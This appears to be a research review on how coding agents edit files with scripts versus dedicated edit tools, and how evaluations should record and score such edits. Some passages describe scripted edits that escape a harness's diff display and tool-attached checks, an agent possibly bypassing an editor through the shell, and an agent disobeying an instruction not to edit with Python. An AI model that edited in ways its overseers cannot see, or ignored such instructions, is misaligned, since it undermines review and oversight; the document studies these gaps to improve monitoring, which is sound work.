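*Don't Transform the Code, Code the Transforms* (Cummins, Seeker and colleagues, 2024) compared handing work to a program with handing it to a model, using Llama 3.1 405B, now an old model. The study used 16 kinds of change to short Python programs, such as deleting additions of zero or turning a loop into a list comprehension. In one condition, the model saw ten examples of a change and rewrote each new program itself. In the other, it wrote a program to make the change and ran it on the ten examples. If that program failed, the model explained what had gone wrong and tried again, up to 50 times.

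Precision, which here measures how accurately each method made the change, was 0.95 for the written programs and 0.60 for direct rewriting. Recall, which measures how often each method spotted a chance to make a change, was 0.99 and 1.00 respectively. So the model rarely overlooked code that needed changing, but it often made mistakes when it rewrote that code itself.

The comparison favours the programs, because direct rewriting got no test results and no second try. But a program has the real advantage that it can be tested first. If it passes ten examples, the same code will run on the eleventh, whereas a model that got ten rewrites right may handle the next one differently. The finished programs averaged 34 lines, so a person could review one program instead of every rewritten file.

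Smaller Llama models needed more attempts to write a working program, but their finished programs did about as well as the large model's. The smaller models did worse than the large one at direct rewriting. Testing apparently made up for much of the difference in ability.

In *Code Transformation Rule Synthesis using LLMs*, Allain, Blot and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 and two open-weight models real code changes and had them write a rule for each change in a language made for searching and rewriting code. Between 68% and 100% of GPT-5.4's rules ran, depending on the language and the set of changes. Most failures came from formatting, such as an explanation in the middle of the rule file. The models produced reusable rules much more readily from small local edits than from changes to whole functions.

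A reusable rule can also be too broad. With one of the rule languages, Llama 3.1 8B wrote 793 rules that matched code in more than one place, but Allain and colleagues read them and found many overly general. They also set each model's temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, and note that even this doesn't guarantee the same output twice. The model may therefore write a different rule if asked again, but a rule it has already written doesn't change.

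### SWE-Edit's viewer and editor

Zhang, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Edit*, replaced the usual string replacement tool with two subagents. They argue that an agent exploring a codebase fills its history with irrelevant code, and then has to write precisely formatted edits in the middle of that clutter. In their main experiment, GPT-5 was the main agent and GPT-5 mini ran both subagents. An edit works like this:

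1. The main agent sends a file path and a question, such as where the program reads its timeout.
2. The viewer, a subagent, receives the file with numbered lines and replies with the relevant line ranges.
3. The harness copies those lines into the main agent's history.
4. The main agent decides what to change and describes it in words.
5. The editor, another subagent, receives the file and the description. It writes search-and-replace blocks, or the whole file again if that suits the change better.
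6. The harness applies the edit and shows the main agent the changed regions.

Because the viewer returns only line numbers, it can leave out relevant code but can't misquote it. On 50 test cases, it found 93.8% of the relevant lines and cut the text by about 60%. The main agent can query the viewer again if something seems missing.

These are the averages of three runs on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified:

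| Setup | Resolve rate | Edit calls without a formatting error | Cost of 500 issues |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| String replacement tool | 69.9% | 93.4% | $244 |
| With the viewer only | 70.3% | 94.3% | $225 |
| With the editor only | 71.3% | 96.1% | $268 |
| With both | 72.0% | 96.9% | $200 |

Using the editor subagent alone raised the cost, because the main agent looked at files more often when it could describe edits in words. Adding the viewer made that extra reading cheap. With both subagents, GPT-5 still accounted for $180 of the $200, so the saving came mainly from keeping code out of its history. Its uncached input fell by 34.5%.

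The gain of 2.1 percentage points equals about ten more issues. All three runs with both subagents scored 72.0%, and the baseline varied by less than a point, so luck probably doesn't explain the gain, though three runs are few. The main agent also kept its shell, and Zhang and colleagues don't report how often it used a script to bypass the editor.

These scores are low by current standards. *SLR-Eval* (2026) reports a best result of 97% on this benchmark by September 2026, which leaves few failures for an editor to prevent, though the cost saving could still matter.

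The editor had a larger effect on formatting with three other main agents, Kimi K2, MiniMax-M2.1 and GLM-4.7. On 100 issues, the share of edit calls without a formatting error rose from 76–82% to 94–96%. Resolve rates rose by only 1.6 to 4.1 points, so most of the earlier formatting errors had probably led to a retry rather than a failed task.

An edit can be correctly formatted and still make the wrong change. Zhang and colleagues also tested models as possible editors on 500 changes from real pull requests, with instructions written by GPT-4.1. GPT-5 mini followed the format 96.1% of the time, but GPT-4.1 judged only 77.5% of its edits equivalent to the real change. GPT-5 did no better, at 77.2%, which suggests that many of the instructions were too vague or that the judge was too strict. If the instructions were vague, a better editor wouldn't help much, because it would still lack the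 missing details.

Handing edits to a weak second model can also lower the resolve rate. With Qwen3-8B as the editor, the rate fell to 68.5%, below the 69.9% that GPT-5 reached with the ordinary tool. Training Qwen3-8B for editing brought the rate back to 69.9%. Upgrading the editor from GPT-5 mini to GPT-5 added only 0.4 points, at nearly six times the editor's cost.

### A subagent that only searches

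Zhang and colleagues changed both the model and the division of labour, but Xu and colleagues kept the model the same in the search condition of their six-interface study. In that condition, a second copy of the model answered the main agent's questions using only bash commands such as `grep`, with no code index or other information that the main agent couldn't have found itself.

Recall in this table is the share of the relevant files that the agent read, and precision is the share of the files it read that were relevant:

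| Model | Recall, shell only | Recall, with search subagent | Precision, shell only | Precision, with search subagent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3Coder-30B | 0.406 | 0.452 | 0.938 | 0.891 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.548 | 0.601 | 0.939 | 0.844 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.578 | 0.643 | 0.919 | 0.816 |

All three models found more of the relevant files but also read more irrelevant ones. For Sonnet 4.5, the irrelevant share rose from 8% to 18%. The researchers used successful attempts to infer which files were relevant, but people who checked 619 file reads by hand mostly agreed with those labels.

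Xu and colleagues think the subagent broadened the search because the main agent asked more varied questions. Its early searches did differ more from one attempt to the next. Part of that difference may be superficial, since English questions with the same meaning can be worded differently, while `grep` patterns for the same name tend to look alike.

Finding more files didn't clearly produce better fixes. Resolve rates stayed similar, and the finished patches varied only slightly more. Sonnet 4.5 became more consistent, and its pass^9 rose from 0.252 to 0.295, the best of its six setups. Kimi K2.5 became less consistent, and its pass^9 fell from 0.266 to 0.235, its worst result. Perhaps Sonnet was better at ignoring the irrelevant code, but the study didn't test this.

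### Live-SWE-agent and scripts that become tools

In *Live-SWE-agent*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025) had agents turn their scripts into tools while working on a task. They started from the shell-only mini-SWE-agent and added two instructions for the model. The first, in the opening prompt, was to write its own tools in Python, including at least a simple edit tool. The second, repeated after each command, was to consider whether another tool would help.

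A tool here is a script that the agent saves and runs again with different arguments. The batch script for the `timeout` task has its file names and replacements written into it, whereas a tool would take them as input. One agent wrote an edit tool that could replace, insert or delete lines, and that printed a warning if it didn't find the old text. An ordinary edit tool also makes this check, but `sed` doesn't. Other tools were more specialised, such as one for displaying library records in the MARC format.

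On SWE-bench Verified, all four models did better than in plain mini-SWE-agent:

| Model | Resolve rate, mini-SWE-agent | Resolve rate, Live-SWE-agent | Cost per issue, before → after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 mini | 59.8% | 63.0% | $0.04 → $0.05 |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% | 68.4% | $0.28 → $0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.6% | 75.4% | $0.56 → $0.68 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 77.4% | $0.46 → $0.48 |

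The gains are similar in size, which makes chance a less likely explanation, though each agent tried each issue only once. It is less clear that the tools caused the gains. In a smaller test on 50 issues, Sonnet 4.5 solved 62% with no instructions about tools. With an instruction to make tools in the opening prompt, it created an average of 2.9 per issue and solved 64%, one more issue. Adding the message after each command raised the average only to 3.3 tools, but the resolve rate rose to 76%. The message may have led to better tools, as Xia and colleagues believe. It also made the model review its work after every command, which could have helped even without tools. Testing a message that requested a review without mentioning tools would have separated the two effects.

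Weak models did worse. GPT-5 nano fell from 44% to 14% on the same 50 issues because it didn't understand what the tools were for and often got stuck in a loop.

Later results with stronger models are mixed. The project's own page, *Live-SWE-agent*, reported 79.2% with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. *AgentSPEX* (2026), which presents a competing system, lists Live-SWE-agent at 74.6%, below plain mini-SWE-agent at 76.2%.

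Live-SWE-agent discarded its tools after each issue, and Xia and colleagues proposed keeping useful ones for later tasks. Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026) tested that idea in *Is Bash All You Need?* with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The agents did 654 tasks, mostly office work and professional analysis, once with only bash and once with bash and a folder of tools that carried over from task to task. Average scores with the folder were 1.6 points lower on one benchmark and 0.2 points lower on the other, both within the margin of error.

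The agents created 75 tools and used 42 of them in later tasks. They used some often, especially `extract_text.py`, which extracts text from documents. Saved tools made the agents' commands shorter, but on the document-heavy benchmark, tasks that used them took an average of 63,000 more tokens than the same tasks with bash alone.

Mak and colleagues found that GPT-5.5's calls to saved tools succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 86% for new code. Most of that gap came from calls with arguments the tool rejected, so a saved tool can fail for the same reason as an edit tool. Saved tools may be more useful in a codebase that needs the same kind of change every week, but Mak and colleagues didn't test that.

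### Three ways to make the `timeout` change

A program suits the original rename because most of it follows one rule. If that rule works on the structure of the code, it can also handle the `subprocess` call. In Python, `timeout = 30` on its own line is an assignment, while `timeout=5` inside a call is a named argument. Tools such as ast-grep, which Allain and colleagues tested, can match one without the other. Some named arguments may still refer to the program's own setting, so the agent would have to check those separately.

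A saved tool makes sense only if there are more settings to rename. If the owner also wants units in the names of `interval` and `delay`, the agent could write `rename_setting.py`, which takes the old name, the new name and the expected number of matches. The exceptions for `timeout` might be wrong for `delay`, so the agent should also pass in the exceptions for each setting.

With SWE-Edit's editor, the rename would take 12 requests, one per file, so it wouldn't save steps over direct edits. Each request cost about half a cent in Zhang and colleagues' main experiment. The editor would probably leave the `subprocess` call unchanged. But each request includes only one file, so if a function receives a value called `timeout` from elsewhere, the editor may not be able to tell whether that value is the setting.

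A second model is more useful than a program when each edit needs judgement. Suppose the owner wants the setting to hold milliseconds instead of seconds. Code that passes it to `time.sleep` must divide by 1,000, code that multiplies it by 1,000 must stop doing so, and a log message may need a new label. Writing a rule that covers every case could take longer than making the edits. The main agent can reasonably edit 12 files itself, but with several hundred, it could send each file to a subagent with an explanation of where the value comes from.

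The agent can also combine a program and a second model for a large rename. A program lists every match with a few lines of context, the model marks the ones that refer to the setting being renamed, and another program changes only those. Like SWE-Edit's viewer, the model returns only line numbers, so it can pick the wrong place but can't garble the code. The agent can run the marking step twice and look closely at any match where the answers differ, but this won't catch a mistake the model makes both times. A person can also check the short marked list before any file changes.

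## How should evaluations record and judge scripted edits?

An evaluation should record which files change at each step, because counting calls to the edit tool can miss most of an agent's edits. Badertdinov and Golubev (2026) found in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* that GPT-5.5 in Codex made 30.9% of its edits through the harness's own edit tool, while Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code made 92.4% that way.

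Scoring a scripted edit is harder than recording it. A script and a direct edit may produce identical files, but a user may still care whether the change was easy to review, how much it put at risk and whether it followed instructions.

### What goes unrecorded

When Mattzq caught GPT-6 Astra scripting its edits, the agent had said it changed files, but neither the Codex app nor the command-line version showed any changes. Mattzq assumed that Codex builds its display from `apply_patch` calls, which would explain this, though nobody in the thread confirmed it. Another participant mentioned cases on Windows where Codex had built the wrong path to the Git repository, so a blank diff doesn't prove that a script made the edit. According to a later reply, Codex updates have fixed some blank-diff problems.

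Mattzq's workaround saved a copy of each file before a Python program wrote to it, compared the copy with the result and passed the difference to Codex. After more trouble, Mattzq dropped the workaround and relied on Git. That is sensible for one person's project, but a plain `git diff` leaves out new files that Git doesn't track and changes the agent has already staged.

An undercount also distorts measures based on it, such as edits per task or the step at which the agent first changed the code. An agent that scripts its edits will seem to edit less, and later, than it does. More generally, checks attached to one tool may not cover changes made through another.

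### Comparing files before and after each step

The most direct remedy is to compare the files before and after every step, whichever tool the agent used. *Before the First Edit?*, the study of when guidance reaches an agent, took this approach. It separates five events:

1. The researchers assign a run to receive guidance.
2. The agent makes a request that the guidance rule covers.
3. The rule triggers.
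4. The guidance reaches the agent.
5. A source file changes.

The first four events depend on the harness and its rules, and only the fifth is a change to the code. In the 500 Pi runs from *PAUSE*, the rule triggered 261 times and a plan reached the agent 260 times. A report that listed only assignments and triggers would leave out the 136 runs in which a Python file changed without a trigger.

For its own experiments, the study hashed every Python file before and after each action. It first tested this method on 39 prepared actions, of which 24 changed the code and 15 did not, and the hashes classified all of them correctly. One command reported an error but had still changed a file, and another reported success but had written back the same text, so the exit code would have been misleading in both cases.

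The method has had less testing on live agents. In the study's three sets of live runs, which used two small Qwen2.5-Coder models, the agents always made their first change to the code with the edit tool. The prepared actions are therefore the only direct evidence that the hashes detect a first edit made by script, though there is no obvious reason a live agent's script would be harder to detect.

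Hashes miss a change that the agent makes and undoes within one step, and this version covered only Python files. Another program running at the same time could also change a file, and that change would be wrongly attributed to the agent. A hash can't show what changed, so saving the file's contents is better. Some tools already do this by recording each step in a separate Git repository.

A recorded change can still be a bad one. In the last set of live runs, 15 of 76 changed some code, but only seven of those passed the local tests. One run cut a 662-line module to eight lines, and the result still passed a syntax check.

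A good record of the `timeout` rule script would contain its full text, its output and the changed lines. A reader would see 13 changes in one step, including the unwanted one to the `subprocess` call. The record should keep the script's text even if the agent later deletes the file, as Cursor's agent did with `fix_defaults.py`.

### Classifying edits in existing logs

Most existing logs have no snapshots, so researchers have to infer the edits from the commands. Badertdinov and Golubev wrote a program that uses fixed rules to sort tool calls into categories such as searching, reading, changing files and testing. They applied it to 143,209 trajectories from 117 models working on recent GitHub issues. For two models, they also compared the editing methods in a generic harness and in the developer's own:

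| Model and harness | Edit tool | Text written by a shell command | Python script |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.7, generic harness | 37.0% | 24.4% | 4.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 92.4% | 5.4% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5, generic harness | 0.5% | 14.9% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 30.9% | 7.1% | 54.6% |

The rows don't add up to 100%, so some edits fell outside these three groups.

This comparison on 110 real issues is much better evidence of how often agents script their edits than the 22% from OpenAI's three-task test. Most issues of this kind need ordinary fixes rather than changes across a whole repository, so GPT-5.5 evidently writes Python for much of its routine editing, even in Codex.

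Model families also differ more than the users' complaints suggested. In the generic harness, the Python share was 55.1% for GPT-5.4 and 72.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude models used Python far less, though their share rose from 0.3% with Opus 4.6 to 7.7% with Opus 5. The harness also makes a difference. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 both used fewer Python scripts in their own developer's harness than in the generic one.

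The exact percentages are uncertain. To check the classifier, Badertdinov and Golubev had six language models label 500 actions and kept the labels on which at least five agreed. The classifier matched those labels 82.4% of the time for the type of action, but only 68.8% for whether a change created, edited or deleted a file. The sample overrepresented rare and ambiguous commands, so the classifier may do better on typical ones. But the check didn't cover the division into edit tool, shell and Python.

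Errors of that size could hardly produce the gap between 54.6% and 0.2%, but they could easily produce a difference of a few points. The table also doesn't separate rule scripts from batch scripts, so it doesn't show how many of GPT-5.5's scripts applied a general rule and how many contained replacements the model had written out one by one.

### Testing which changes were necessary

Evaluators who record individual changes can also test whether each one was needed. Goel and colleagues traced the blocks of 7,660 successful patches to the steps that produced them, then undid each block on its own and reran the task's tests. They counted a block as unneeded if the tests still passed.

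Their example is a function, `parse_date`, that should return nothing for an empty string but raises an error. The agent's patch has four blocks: the fix, an extra check on the input's type, a debugging message and a renamed variable. The test fails only when the fix is undone, so only one of the four blocks is needed.

The same method could catch a script whose pattern matches too much. If no test runs the `subprocess` call, the `timeout` patch passes even though it makes an unwanted change to that call. Undoing that change would leave the tests passing, so the method would flag it. But it would also flag a correct change in code that the tests never run.

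Goel and colleagues measured this second problem by applying the method to developers' own patches for SWE-bench Verified. The tests alone marked 33% of the developers' code blocks as unneeded. Adding checks written by a language model, which compared the program's behavior with and without each block, reduced the figure to 3%. An evaluation that used only the tests would therefore overstate how much unnecessary code a script had changed.

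Judged by the tests alone, an average of 11% of the code blocks in an agent's patch on SWE-bench Verified were unneeded. Agents wrote only 154 of the 3,987 unneeded blocks while exploring or debugging, and wrote most of the rest while working on the fix. Throwaway scripts and debugging messages almost never remained in the finished patch, so agents seem to clean up after themselves when they succeed.

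This approach has two drawbacks for studying scripts. It credits each block to the last step that changed any of its lines, so if a script writes ten lines and a direct edit then corrects one, the direct edit gets credit for the whole block. Snapshots would solve this problem. The study also includes only patches that passed their tests, which leaves out scripts that made the task fail, so future studies would need to keep failed runs as well.

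### Should the score depend on the method?

The argument for scoring only the outcome is that a correct file is correct however the agent produced it. A benchmark that penalised scripts would favour Claude models over GPT models even when their patches were equally good. It would also penalise an agent for sensibly renaming something in 40 files with one command.

Heavy shell use is not necessarily wasteful either, since dedicated tools raised token use for two of the three models that Xu and colleagues tested. Mak and colleagues compared five interfaces on office and professional tasks. Agents with only bash scored higher than agents with either of the two interfaces that had no shell, and bash was among the cheapest options. Adding dedicated tools to bash brought no detectable gain.

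Agents with the same success rate can work very differently, which is the argument for scoring the process as well. Badertdinov and Golubev compared 60 pairs of agents that used the same harness and had solve rates within one percentage point. All 60 pairs differed measurably on at least two of six measures, such as how much they explored the code and how often they ran tests. Differences that large appeared only 6.4% of the time when they compared runs of the same agent in the same way.

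*AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) scores both the agent's result and how the agent reached it. The benchmark has 16 programming scenarios in Java, each run once with a neutral simulated user and once with an irritable one. Automatic checks, such as running the project's tests, produce one score. A language model, GPT-5.4, reads the trajectory and scores the end result, compliance with instructions, avoidable mistakes, pleasantness and use of tools. The overall score is the average of all six.

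The results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 show how far outcome and process can diverge:

| Harness | Passed automatic checks | Tool-use score | Overall score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Code | 90.6% | 58.0 | 70.1 |
| Podivilov and colleagues' own harness | 81.2% | 83.0 | 70.2 |

Claude Code is clearly ahead on outcome alone. The average puts the two level, which hides the differences in both the results and how the agent worked.

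The benchmark's criticism of shell use comes from its report on one model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The judge found "avoidable shell-heavy churn" in 15 of 32 reviews, and thought the agent should have used structured tools for reading, searching and editing. Much of this churn was repeated searching and reading, or rerunning a formatter after it had succeeded, so the 15 reviews aren't a count of scripted edits. The judge also didn't test whether structured tools would have been more efficient. A more serious criticism in the same report is that some bulk replacements and `sed` commands corrupted code.

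Model judges differ in which agents they favor. Podivilov and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the same trajectories, which the two models had produced. The judges picked different winners in 23% of comparisons. In 18% of all comparisons, each judge chose its own family's agent, and in 5% each chose the other's. The researchers haven't yet published a comparison with human reviewers.

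### Can a judge tell whether the script caused the failure?

Suppose an agent runs a script at step 20 and a test fails at step 30. To say how much the script mattered, a judge would need to know what would have happened with direct edits from the same point:

```text
effect = average result if the agent runs the script at step 20
         - average result if it makes direct edits at step 20
         (with steps 1 to 19 unchanged)
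```

In *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026), He, Shi and colleagues define the effect of a step this way. They studied 499 attempts to find the files relevant to an issue, and replayed attempts from intermediate points to see how the results varied. The effects of individual steps were too small to measure reliably with a practical number of replays. Judges that read the whole trajectory still blamed particular steps, and their answers shifted systematically when later steps were visible.

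He et al. conclude that such judges often measure how relevant a step looks rather than whether it caused the outcome. The attempts they studied involved finding files, not editing them. A script that changes 40 files at once could have a much larger effect than a single search, which may make its effect easier to measure. Even so, a large script followed by a failed test isn't enough evidence for a judge to conclude that the script caused the failure.

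Evaluations should probably use the outcome as the main score and report a few facts about the process separately. Those facts should describe consequences for the user, and the agent's choice of tool is a poor substitute for them.

An evaluation can record whether the user could see the complete diff and the script's text, since both affect how easy the edit is to review. A five-line rule script with a full diff may be easier to review than 40 separate edits, but a script with no visible diff is harder. The evaluation can also record whether the agent reviewed its own changes. Badertdinov and Golubev found that Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code inspected its changes after the last edit in 12.7% of runs at the lowest reasoning setting and 66.8% at the highest.

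A careless script can produce the right files and get full marks under outcome scoring, although the same habit could cause damage on the next task. To measure this risk, an evaluation could record which files the command was able to change, whether the script counted its matches before writing, and whether someone could restore the originals. Scoring repeated attempts with pass^k would also reveal some of the risk.

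An agent that edits files with Python after the user told it not to has disobeyed, even if the edit is correct. The judge needs the exact instructions to decide whether an agent disobeyed, because prompts such as OpenAI's for Codex allow some scripts but not others.

If evaluators averaged these facts into the main score, an agent could make up for a wrong patch with a neat trajectory, or for a dangerous command with a correct patch.

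### An experiment to separate the causes

Better records would show how often agents script their edits, but not why. On the same issues and in the same generic harness, GPT-5.5 used Python for 69.0% of its edits and Opus 4.7 for 4.6%. Both models know Python well and could save steps with a script, so neither familiarity nor the steps saved can explain the gap alone. Differences in training or in the rate of failed edit calls could explain it.

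An experiment could separate these causes by giving an agent both an edit tool and a shell, and varying five things independently:

- **The number of places to change:** 1, 3, 12 or 40.
- **The edit tool's failure rate:** the harness rejects none, 10% or 30% of valid edit calls at random, with an ordinary error message.
- **The tool's schema:** either the format the model's developer uses, or an unfamiliar one that does the same job.
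- **The price of a step:** the prompt gives either a low or a high price for each step.
- **The instructions:** the prompt says nothing about editing methods, recommends the edit tool or recommends scripts.

The main explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | What should increase scripting | What should make little difference |
|---|---|---|
| Scripts save steps | More places to change; a higher price per step | An unfamiliar schema, if the calls still work |
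| Edit calls fail | More rejected calls, with scripts following a rejection | More places, if the tool never fails |
| The model trained with another edit tool | An unfamiliar schema, even before any call fails | A higher price per step |
| The model finds Python and the shell more familiar | Little, because scripts are already common for a single change | More rejected calls; a higher price per step |
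| The prompt encourages scripts | A recommendation to use scripts | The other changes, if the prompt says nothing |

Several explanations could be partly right, so the combinations of conditions matter. If scripting increased with the number of places to edit only when the edit tool sometimes failed, that would suggest the agent was reacting to failures, since more places mean more edit calls that could be rejected. If scripting increased just as much when the tool never failed, saving steps would be the better explanation.

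The schema needs particular care because an unfamiliar format also causes malformed calls. Strict tool invocation eliminated malformed calls in Ronacher's tests, so it would help keep the failure rate the same for both formats. The agent's first edit is also informative because no edit call has failed before it.

The effect of price is harder to test because a model doesn't pay for its steps and may not know their price. The experiment can only measure how the model responds to a stated price. An agent that ignored that price might still have learned during training to finish in fewer steps.

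The tasks could be renames in small repositories, with a known correct result for every occurrence of the name and a few exceptions such as the `subprocess` call. The harness would save the files at every step, so researchers could count scripted edits directly and see how many occurrences each method got wrong.

The full design has 144 combinations (4 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 3). Running each one 20 times takes 2,880 runs per model, about a quarter of the 11,700 that Xu and colleagues collected for three models. That should usually be enough to detect a difference of five or six percentage points between the two schemas or the two prices. Comparing individual combinations would take more runs. The experiment should include at least one GPT model and one Claude model, because the cause may differ between them.

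Existing studies have tested parts of this. OpenAI varied the instructions, and Ronacher compared schemas but counted malformed calls rather than scripts. Xu and colleagues changed the whole interface without separately varying the failure rate, the overhead of each step or the number of places to edit.

### What a script doesn't show by itself

A scripted edit isn't evidence that an agent is incompetent. GPT-5.5 is a strong model and writes Python for most of its edits. An agent's tool calls may also fail for reasons outside the model. In *AgentLens*, Kimi K2.6 came last with an overall score of 28.1, and 20 of its 21 tool-use reviews reported malformed calls. Podivilov and colleagues traced the problem to OpenRouter, the service that connected the model to the harness. An agent with this problem might reasonably switch to whichever tool still worked.

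A missing diff also doesn't show an **intent to conceal**. In the case Mattzq reported, the agent said it had changed the files, but Codex didn't display the changes. The model may have no information about what the user can see. Deleting a temporary script is weak evidence of concealment, because removing scratch files is normal practice and agents' successful patches rarely contain any. An agent that denied making a change that the record contains would be more suspicious.

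A short trajectory can also look like good planning. In the generic harness, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 12.8 actions per task, about half as many as GPT-5.4, and made more of its edits with Python. It may have planned better or just learned to put more into each command. Badertdinov and Golubev looked only at tool calls and warn against treating patterns in those calls as evidence of a model's reasoning.

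The steps before the script are more informative. If an agent searches for `timeout`, notices the `subprocess` call and writes a rule that excludes it, the agent has planned for the exception. A count check is also part of a plan, but only if the agent got the expected number by reading the matches rather than by running the script's own pattern.
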